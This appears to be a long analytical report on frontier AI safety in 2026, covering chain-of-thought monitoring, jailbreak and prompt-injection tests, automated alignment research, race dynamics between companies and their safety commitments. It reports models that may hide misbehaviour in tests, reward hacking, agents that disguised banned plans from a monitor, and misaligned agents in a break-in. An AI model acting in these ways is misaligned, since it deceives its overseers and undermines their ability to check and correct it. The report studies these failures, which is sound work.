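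Astra's design may be part of the reason. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run a model's calculations through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next piece of text. More of the model's reasoning can then happen in numbers that people cannot read. The safety experts in the report feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. They were not necessarily worried that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting non-profit, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

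Researchers at OpenAI knew that monitoring a model's chain of thought was a fragile check, but OpenAI still released a model that weakened it. The company has since extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools for outside customers, and says that the field needs ways to audit alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought. Extra monitoring helps, but it works less well if the model's reasoning reveals less.

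Astra therefore comes close to the case METR worried about in June, a model that misbehaves less in tests and is better at hiding misbehaviour. A better-aligned model could produce the same test scores. OpenAI's results make that explanation plausible but do not rule out that Astra is hiding misbehaviour.

### Biological misuse

The 2016 paper dealt only with accidents, so it did not cover people who use AI to make biological weapons. But companies did act on a prediction of this danger. Several developers added safeguards in 2025, before any such harm had occurred.

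It is harder to know how well the safeguards work. One way around them is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks covering biology, violence and hacking. Half of the jailbreaks came from an attacking AI system that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra could not simply have learned the attacker's style. OpenAI reports high refusal rates in these tests, which it ran without the additional filters that protect the public version.

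A model that refuses most jailbreaks can still be vulnerable to a determined attacker. If a model resists 99% of jailbreaks and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). OpenAI therefore also ran a stricter test, which Astra passes only if it withstands every attack in a series. Astra did better than earlier models.

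There is some outside evidence for a related safeguard. Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI systems, tested Astra against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in something like a web page or an email take over an agent. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. That is a real improvement, but the test did not cover biological weapons.

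Refusal tests also don't measure whether a novice with the model would get further towards a weapon than a novice without it, which is the most important question. Answering it would take a controlled trial of practical laboratory work. The absence of attacks so far is weak evidence, because biological attacks were rare before AI too.

### AI systems that repair other AI systems

The most encouraging evidence about remedies comes from an experiment in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures in small open-weight models. The failures were sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), giving in to jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination (claims a source doesn't support), social bias, privacy violations,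 reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

Five agents worked in parallel on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks without showing the agent the test questions.

The score was the share of the gap to perfection that a method closed:

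share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 on a test with a maximum of 1 has closed half the gap to a perfect score (0.3 ÷ 0.6). Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. This applies the 2016 suggestion of combining several rewards, so an agent can't succeed by exploiting a single flawed test.

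Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The improvements carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen, and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The agents also outperformed 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise a method. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six human researchers averaged 20%. These figures compare the agents' best methods with the average human proposal, and Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%. The comparison also favours the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the winning automated method was the best of roughly 150.

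In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap within about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This matters because companies may eventually rely on weaker AI systems to align stronger ones.

A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents produced (2.4%). Most of these agents retrained the same model in case chance gave it a higher score, but a few tried to disguise a banned plan from the reviewer. No winning method came from an attempt the monitor had caught. Anthropic trusts the monitor because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its cheating in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

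The repairs may also have made the models worse in ways the experiment could not detect. After training with the winning methods, the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the test could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a normal part of building a frontier model.

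A more basic limit is that the agents need something to measure. They can reduce sycophancy because researchers already know what it looks like and have built tests for it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that experts can quickly find remedies for problems they already understand, but much weaker evidence about problems they have not yet noticed.

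It also shows little about tasks where people can't reliably judge the answer, the problem the 2016 paper called scalable oversight. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to have Claude work on that problem too, but treats supervising AI systems smarter than people as an open research area.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Experts foresaw each of the main problems, but their remedies have had mixed success:

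| Problem | When experts foresaw it | Main remedies | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 2016, by Amodei and colleagues | Penalties for cheating, several measures at once, trip wires | Severe in Sol; much lower in OpenAI's tests of Astra |
| Models that recognise tests | 2016, as a warning about trip wires | Measuring how recognisable each test is | All 12 models that Li and colleagues tested did well above chance |
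| Reasoning that people can't monitor | 2025, by researchers including some at OpenAI | Not training models to make their reasoning look innocent; more monitoring | Worse in Astra than in Sol, according to OpenAI |
| Biological misuse | By 2025, in tests before release | Training models to refuse, extra filters | Safeguards in use; their effect on a real attempt remains uncertain |

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general version of this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what effects it will have. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for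 proof may leave people exposed to serious harm.

AI doesn't fit the first half of Collingridge's dilemma very well. Researchers described reward hacking while AI agents were still playing video games, long before companies gave them access to real computer systems. But their warning that agents would exploit flawed measures was too general to use as a design, because it didn't cover which flaws Sol would find or how to remove them all.

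The second half fits better. By 2026, reinforcement learning was central to how companies built frontier models, so no developer could easily give it up, even though it encourages reward hacking. Readable reasoning may be at an earlier stage. If few models use designs like Astra's, companies can still agree to limit those designs fairly easily, but that will get harder as more products depend on them.

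Collingridge advised favouring decisions that can be reversed if they turn out to be wrong. For an AI company, this would mean keeping to designs that its staff can inspect, even when a design that is harder to inspect performs better. This would put the company at a disadvantage, because a competitor could choose the other design and sell a better product.

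## Does competition make careful companies less careful?

A company can take too little care even if it has no rivals, because most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Competition makes this worse, because if a company delays a product to make it safer, customers who would have waited can buy a similar one from a rival. Both effects make companies less likely to adopt safety measures. Competition also makes it more important that those measures cover every company, because a careful company has to consider what its least careful rival will do.

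### Who pays for a precaution

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a company could delay a new model by a month to improve its safeguards, which would lower the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The delay is worth $20 billion to society (0.001 × $20 trillion). But a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, however much damage it does, so the delay is worth only $1 billion to its shareholders (0.001 × $1 trillion).

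If the delay costs the company $5 billion, society still gains a net $15 billion, leaving aside what customers lose by waiting. But the company loses a net $4 billion, so it would release the model on time if it cared only about its own value.

The company may lose much of that $5 billion only because it has competitors. If it had no rivals, its customers would have to wait, and the delay might cost it just $500 million. It would then choose the precaution out of self-interest, because $500 million is less than $1 billion. The other $4.5 billion is business that rivals take, which hurts the company but costs society much less.

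Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, treats this as one of several distortions in the frontier AI industry. He also points out that a company pays the full cost of its safety research while much of the benefit goes to others. A serious accident could damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power in 1979, so one company's care also benefits its competitors.

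His analysis supports the earlier point that markets protect customers better than they protect outsiders. He works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the form of compulsory insurance he recommends. But his account of the problem rests on standard economics.

### A race in which nobody wants a disaster

The company in the example can escape most of the damage. Shah argued in 2019 that leaders who expected to die in the catastrophe they caused might behave differently. But in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied a race in which every competitor suffers fully from a disaster, and found that competitors may still cut precautions.

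In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

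Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. Here *e* stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each of which knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by *d* and chooses a safety level *s*. The follower can do one of two things:

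- Overtake: it has to cut its own safety below *s* − *d*, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − *d* to it.
- Let the leader win: the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower.

The follower has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*. Subtracting *s* from both sides and rearranging gives *s* ≤ *d* ÷ *e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it goes up to that limit, and no safety level can exceed 1:

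leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and (lead ÷ enmity)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Three cases show how it works:

| Lead | Enmity | Lead ÷ enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the second case, the follower would have to drop below a safety level of 0.2 to win, and winning that way would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5) to the follower, so the follower stays behind.

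Both teams in this race care about safety. The leader would choose complete safety if it were alone, but in the first case it accepts an 80% chance of disaster because the follower would otherwise overtake it by taking fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams could reach this point gradually, as each cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others.

They also calculated the average risk when chance determines each team's capability. The results below use their formulas for teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2:

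| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, partly because the two strongest are more likely to be close in capability. This doesn't hold when skill matters far more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

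Surprisingly, information about capabilities can make teams less careful. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capabilities can't tell whether cutting a precaution would change the result, so it has less reason to take the gamble. Once a leader knows that a rival is close behind, it has a definite reason to cut. The test scores that AI companies publish with each new model may therefore add to the risk. The finding gives companies no reason to hide their safety practices, though, because it concerns only information about capabilities. A company that suspects its rivals of cutting corners may feel less pressure to do the same once it can check that they haven't.

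The percentages in these tables are not forecasts. The model assumes a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release products repeatedly and the second-best company can still make money. It also leaves out customers, courts and employees. But it shows that good intentions and a shared fear of disaster may not be enough to keep companies careful, and that a company's caution can depend on how far ahead it is.

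It also suggests ways to reduce the danger, such as merging teams or making them mind losing less. OpenAI's 2018 charter takes the second approach. It promises that OpenAI will stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. This would bring enmity close to zero, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether the other project qualified.

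### When caution is the better choice

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the best-known idea in game theory to the companies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither did. The following invented payoffs for one company have that structure:

| | The other company is careful | The other company rushes |
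|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 0 |
| Rush | 4 | 1 |

Rushing pays more in both columns, so both companies rush and get 1 each, although they could have had 3.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies may not be stuck in this position. All three worked for or advised OpenAI at the time. They described safety as a collective action problem and listed five factors that make cooperation more rational. Each factor corresponds to a change in the example.

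Suppose customers or regulators punish a company that rushes alone, so that its payoff falls from 4 to 2. Being careful is now the best response to a careful rival. If the rival is careful with probability *p*, the average payoff is 3*p* from being careful and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from rushing. Being careful is therefore the better choice when *p* is more than one half.

Five changes would give a company more reason to be careful: it gains less by rushing while its rival is careful, it trusts its rival more to be careful (a higher *p*), both gain more when both are careful, it loses less by being careful while its rival rushes, or the outcome is worse when both rush. More trust alone would not have helped in the original game, because rushing was better even against a rival that was certain to be careful.

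Competition therefore doesn't have to lower every company's standards. But to prevent this, each company needs a way to know what the others are doing, and at least some of the rewards have to change.

Repeated contact could help companies cooperate. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, reviews results known as folk theorems, which show that selfish players can keep cooperating if they meet repeatedly, care enough about the future and can see what the others do. Under those conditions, a company that cheats today loses its rivals' cooperation later. Dasdan argues that AI development doesn't meet these conditions. AI companies do compete repeatedly, but a company that expected its next model to give it a permanent lead would have little reason to worry about later rounds.

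Penalties are another way to change the rewards. In *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), The Anh Han and co-authors modelled an AI race in which teams copy whichever strategies succeed. In the model, punishing every team that took risks sometimes suppressed innovation that would have benefited society. Results were better when teams could choose whether to promise to act safely, and only those that broke the promise were penalised. This approach worked in every version of a short race they considered, whether other teams or an institution imposed the penalty.

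This is the best theoretical support for voluntary commitments, because it shows that companies can choose freely whether to sign. But it depends on the penalty, which the voluntary commitments of 2026 lack.

### Competing to be safer

Customers and employees could change what companies are rewarded for without any agreement between the companies. Like Sacks, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang expects market pressure to hold companies to account, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, so a slowdown in AI development could reduce its sales.

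Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a similar pressure, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few candidates do this. Customers and the media sometimes exert the same kind of pressure, he adds, and other developers can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

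The early history of safety frameworks suggests that competition can spread good practices as well as bad ones. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. However, public pressure and the Seoul commitments also encouraged companies to write these policies.

The race model leaves out this effect, but it is easy to add. Suppose that a company wins back half of the ground it loses by taking precautions, because safer products attract customers and staff. A follower then has to give up twice as much safety to gain the same ground. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead now chooses a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. It would reach complete safety, a level of 1, only if it won back at least 80% of the lost ground.

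How much of a safeguard's cost a company recovers depends on the risk. In the earlier example, the delay cost $5 billion and saved the company's shareholders $1 billion in expected losses. Customers and staff would have to make up the remaining $4 billion. They are unlikely to do that for a safeguard against a pandemic, because each customer receives only a tiny share of the benefit.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by competing to build superintelligence in order to set an example, Anthropic also pushes other companies to build it sooner. He considers Anthropic's standards far too low, so he doesn't think that getting others to copy them justifies the extra speed. Amodei writes that his strategy works best for the leading company, and acknowledges that leading also accelerates the field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the acceleration,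 but nobody can observe how fast the industry would have moved without Anthropic.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic also provides the clearest example of competition weakening a promise. Its original policy committed it to pause training more capable models if it lacked the safeguards they required. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

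Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic also said that the evidence on whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold was often unclear, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. It replaced the pledge with published risk reports and a roadmap of its safety goals.

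The main argument is serious, because in the race model a leader that insists on complete safety can lose to a follower that takes fewer precautions. A pledge with that result would protect nobody. Anthropic's new position also resembles the model's formula, because the company's caution will depend partly on how far ahead it is.

But the argument assumes that Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and Anthropic is judging itself. Any other company can reason the same way. If five companies each believe they are the responsible one, none of them will pause, even if all five would prefer a world in which everyone did. The original pledge was also valuable mainly because it applied when pausing would hurt the company, and a company with a comfortable lead needs a pledge much less.

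Version 3.0 shows that Anthropic, a company known for caution, thought it would give up too much by keeping an unconditional promise while its rivals remained free to continue. Competition may not have been the only reason for the change, since the company gave others as well.

OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. It said it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, publicly admitted that it was making an adjustment, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar provision since October 2024.

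How reasonable such a clause is depends on the kind of danger. Someone who wants help with a weapon will use the model with the weakest safeguards. Once a dangerous model is freely available, strict safeguards on a second, equally capable model may prevent little further harm. They still protect people if the second model is more capable, or if the first company later fixes its safeguards.

The reasoning is much weaker for misalignment. If one company's agents are hard to control, a second company that releases poorly controlled agents adds a new danger, because each system can fail separately and hurt people. A competitor's carelessness therefore gives OpenAI little reason to relax its precautions against losing control.

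OpenAI's last condition also gives less protection than it may seem to. Suppose that OpenAI's safeguards rate 9 out of 10 and a rival releases a model with safeguards that rate 4. OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the rival. The requirement not to increase overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that requirement. If several companies had the same clause, one careless release could lower standards across the industry.

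### The calls to slow down

By July 2026, some people inside the companies wanted everyone to slow down together. OpenAI researchers were among those who signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause some of its training. After the break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios reports that he wanted to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

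In September, Amodei (2026) took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of the time. But he wrote that AI had since begun to speed up its own development, and he had seen from the break-in what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

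Amodei's plan had three steps. AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. This fits the theory well, because admitting evaluators is a relatively small burden, whereas a company that slows down alone could lose its position. Amodei presents coordination as a way for developers to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which they could not count on keeping if they slowed down separately.

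The evaluators could also make the second step easier. He describes them as the key to verifying any commitment on pace. In the example with two companies, they would lead each company to think the other is more likely to be careful.

Other leaders quickly agreed. Altman said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". But TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out in September that no company backing the proposal had named a model it would delay. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models that month.

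Musk and hundreds of others called for a pause in 2023, but Ramos writes in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* that fierce competition, the need to earn a return on huge investments and China's progress kept the race going. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, within four months of signing the call. The financial pressure had grown by 2026. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI had raised $20 billion in a single funding round and that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a possible public share sale.

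Later events weakened TechRadar's complaint. OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release in October, and Anthropic delayed training its next one by at least six weeks. Anthropic did not wait for a joint agreement, and it had dropped its pledge to pause nine months earlier. Companies can therefore accept some delay even when no rule requires it. It is less clear how much competitive advantage Anthropic gave up, because its main rival had also been slowing down. A delay of several weeks is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants.

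### Why companies can't simply agree

If competition keeps one company from slowing down alone, the obvious answer is for all of them to slow down together. One leading developer, quoted in Lawfare, said it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". A company with this policy doesn't need to trust its rivals' motives, as long as it can check what they do.

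Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and an agreement to delay new models could look like such a restriction. Customers might pay more for older products while the companies saved money on development. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside AI companies that working together on safety would attract antitrust scrutiny, and cites Anthropic's request for official guidance on what is allowed. The Lawfare article argues that this uncertainty discourages cooperation, and that the problem is most acute for a joint pause.

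Companies can still cooperate in less risky ways. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants companies to start setting standards together voluntarily, because legislation takes time. But he accepts that some of the agreements that would do most to slow development need government support. Voluntary coordination is therefore limited by law as well as by the companies' willingness, and the most direct way out of the race may require government permission.

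An agreement among American companies would also leave out developers elsewhere. This is one reason Amodei rejects a complete pause, which he thinks would be neither feasible nor desirable. He also thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In the race model's terms, he is describing very high enmity, which makes a leader less willing to give up any of its lead.

Like Sacks, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* alleges regulatory capture, and JD Vance, the US vice president, said that AI companies begging for regulation seemed "a bit of a Trojan horse". We can't use the theory to decide whether they are right, because a sincere company caught in a race and a cynical one that wants to hold back its competitors could both ask for rules that bind everyone. The sacrifices a company makes on its own are better evidence, because a cynical company would have little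 reason to delay its model before any rule applied to its rivals, unless it expected the good publicity to outweigh the disadvantage of the delay.

### Meta's dissent

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected the idea that companies need to slow down together. In a post on 15 September 2026, he argued that every AI company has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace. Users, he said, would not want agents that ignored their instructions, and companies would face liability for harm. Meta had delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" and had not asked anyone else to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

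If his account is accurate, the delay is good evidence against a crude version of the race argument, because a large company gave up months in a competitive market when it thought its product was not ready. The race model is consistent with this in some cases. A team too far behind to win without taking extreme risks has no reason to cut its precautions, and a leader with a big enough lead can be completely safe and still win. The pressure to cut precautions is greatest between companies that are nearly level, so we can infer little from one company's delay about what two others would do if each believed it could win.

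Zuckerberg's reasons resemble Sacks's and have the same limits, since customers rarely punish a company for harming outsiders and liability is limited to what the company can pay. Amodei also runs a company with customers and legal liability, but he draws the opposite conclusion. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

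The two men disagree less about what a responsible company should do. Zuckerberg supports independent evaluators and says Meta already uses them in several areas. He has also committed Meta to spending most of its computing power on products for people rather than on "racing towards recursive self-improvement", and says other companies can do the same. But if the danger comes from AI that improves itself beyond human control, Meta's restraint protects the public only if every other company that could build such a system also holds back, and Zuckerberg's approach leaves that decision to each company.

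## Do companies keep their safety promises?

Zuckerberg's approach works only if companies do what they say. AI companies have made many public safety promises since 2023, and researchers have begun to check them. Companies have kept some and rewritten others, and outsiders can't judge many of the rest because the work happens inside the companies.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Another eight companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

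- attack their own models before release to look for dangers, with help from outside experts
- share information about risks with governments and with one another
- protect the weights of unreleased models from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them
- report what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them
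- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- use AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on these commitments. A company got a point for each one only if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it had done what it promised. The paper doesn't count leaks or news reports, so each company's score depended on what it chose to disclose.

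OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Wang and colleagues give an average of 52% in the published version.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. This is one of the more serious promises, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Across three indicators, the 16 companies earned 8 of 48 possible points (17%), and 11 of them earned none.

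One of those three indicators covered the companies' promise of a "robust insider threat detection program", which is a way to notice an employee who might steal or leak a model. To earn the point, a company had to state publicly that it ran such a programme for its own models or AI services. Two of the researchers scored each company separately and recorded a source and a quotation for each decision.

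Anthropic earned the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk programme among its security measures. The researchers found no such statement from OpenAI, so it scored zero. IBM and Nvidia also scored zero. Both sell related security services, but neither clearly disclosed using them to protect its own models.

Across all the indicators, the two scorers initially agreed on 363 of 480 decisions (76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague. The companies had promised to "protect children", for example, but nobody had specified what would count as doing so.

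### What published evidence can't show

OpenAI may have had a programme for detecting insider threats despite its score of zero. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required them to publish anything. A company could therefore keep most of its promises and still score badly.

The scores can also be too generous. Anthropic earned its point for a line in a policy, but that line doesn't show that the programme would catch a thief. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual abuse.

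Four of the 30 indicators concerned marking AI-generated sound and images, and companies whose main model produced neither got all four points automatically. Apple earned only four points in total.

A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. But the six include the companies that build the most powerful models, and they may have done much of this work without the promise. Some of the others hardly build models, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them.

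An earlier check had a similar difficulty. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work. He thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta, for instance, all paid outsiders to report flaws, but not jailbreaks. He said OpenAI's scheme excluded all problems with its models, yet Wang and colleagues later gave the scheme full marks. This commitment was loose enough that informed people could disagree about whether a company had kept it.

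A company can also technically keep a promise while doing the work badly. OpenAI tested GPT-4o before release, as it had promised, but Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed its internal tests into a single week. One whistleblower said OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe.

Companies have defended their records. Meta told Transformer that it didn't test whether its models could copy themselves, which the commitments mention explicitly. But it said it did test whether they could hack computers autonomously, which might be an earlier sign of the same danger. Meta also claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing details of its models. Wang and colleagues rejected this because they counted only information beyond what was already public. They were more positive about Anthropic's web page, which lists each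 of its commitments next to what it had done. The page is still Anthropic's own account, but it gives outsiders specific claims to check.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check because the frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies later joined the original 16.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 companies that had published a frontier safety framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM and Samsung also signed but are on neither list. If we leave them out, two-thirds of the signatories kept the promise.

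Not all 12 were on time. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the month of the Paris summit, but xAI had only a draft by then and did not release the final version until August 2025.

The promise required almost no new work from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all had frameworks by the end of May 2024. Of the other 15 companies, 9 (60%) kept the promise. This is still reasonable evidence that a joint promise with a deadline can get companies to write a policy.

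### What the frameworks commit companies to

Publishing a framework doesn't necessarily commit a company to much. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving a firm promise ("we will") a higher score than a vague one ("we may consider").

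One criterion is whether a framework states the most risk the company will accept. This limit could be a number of deaths for biological risks, an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks, or a description of an unacceptable scenario. Every company scored below 25% on setting such limits. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them.

The median framework scored 18% overall. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The standard was deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

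The companies could do better by copying the best parts of each other's policies. Suppose one company scores 50% for its risk committee and 10% for its emergency plans, while another scores 10% and 50%. Each averages 30%, but a company that copied the better half of each policy would score 50%. Stelling and colleagues did the same calculation for all 65 criteria and got 54%, three times the median score. The difference was largest for governance, where a company that copied the best provisions would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Many of these provisions, such as naming an executive responsible for risk, don't depend on unsolved technical problems, though a provision that works at one company may not work at another.

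SaferAI discloses a possible conflict of interest. It helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, and G42 came third with 24%. Readers can check the scores because the researchers published the quotation and reasoning behind each one.

The study grades companies' written safety frameworks rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a short framework can score lower than a careless one with a long framework. Companies also have a legal reason to write vaguely, since a detailed commitment may make them liable if they break it. Stelling and colleagues reply that frameworks are supposed to make companies accountable in this way. They also point out that xAI promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, but released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report those results.

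### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. xAI did not formally break the draft, because it was not a binding policy, but the final framework, published the following month, no longer contained those thresholds.

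Stelling and colleagues found that other companies had also weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. Some changes may have been sensible, because a threshold that looked right in 2023 could turn out to measure the wrong thing. If a company doesn't explain a change, outsiders can't tell whether it learned of a problem with the promise or just found it inconvenient.

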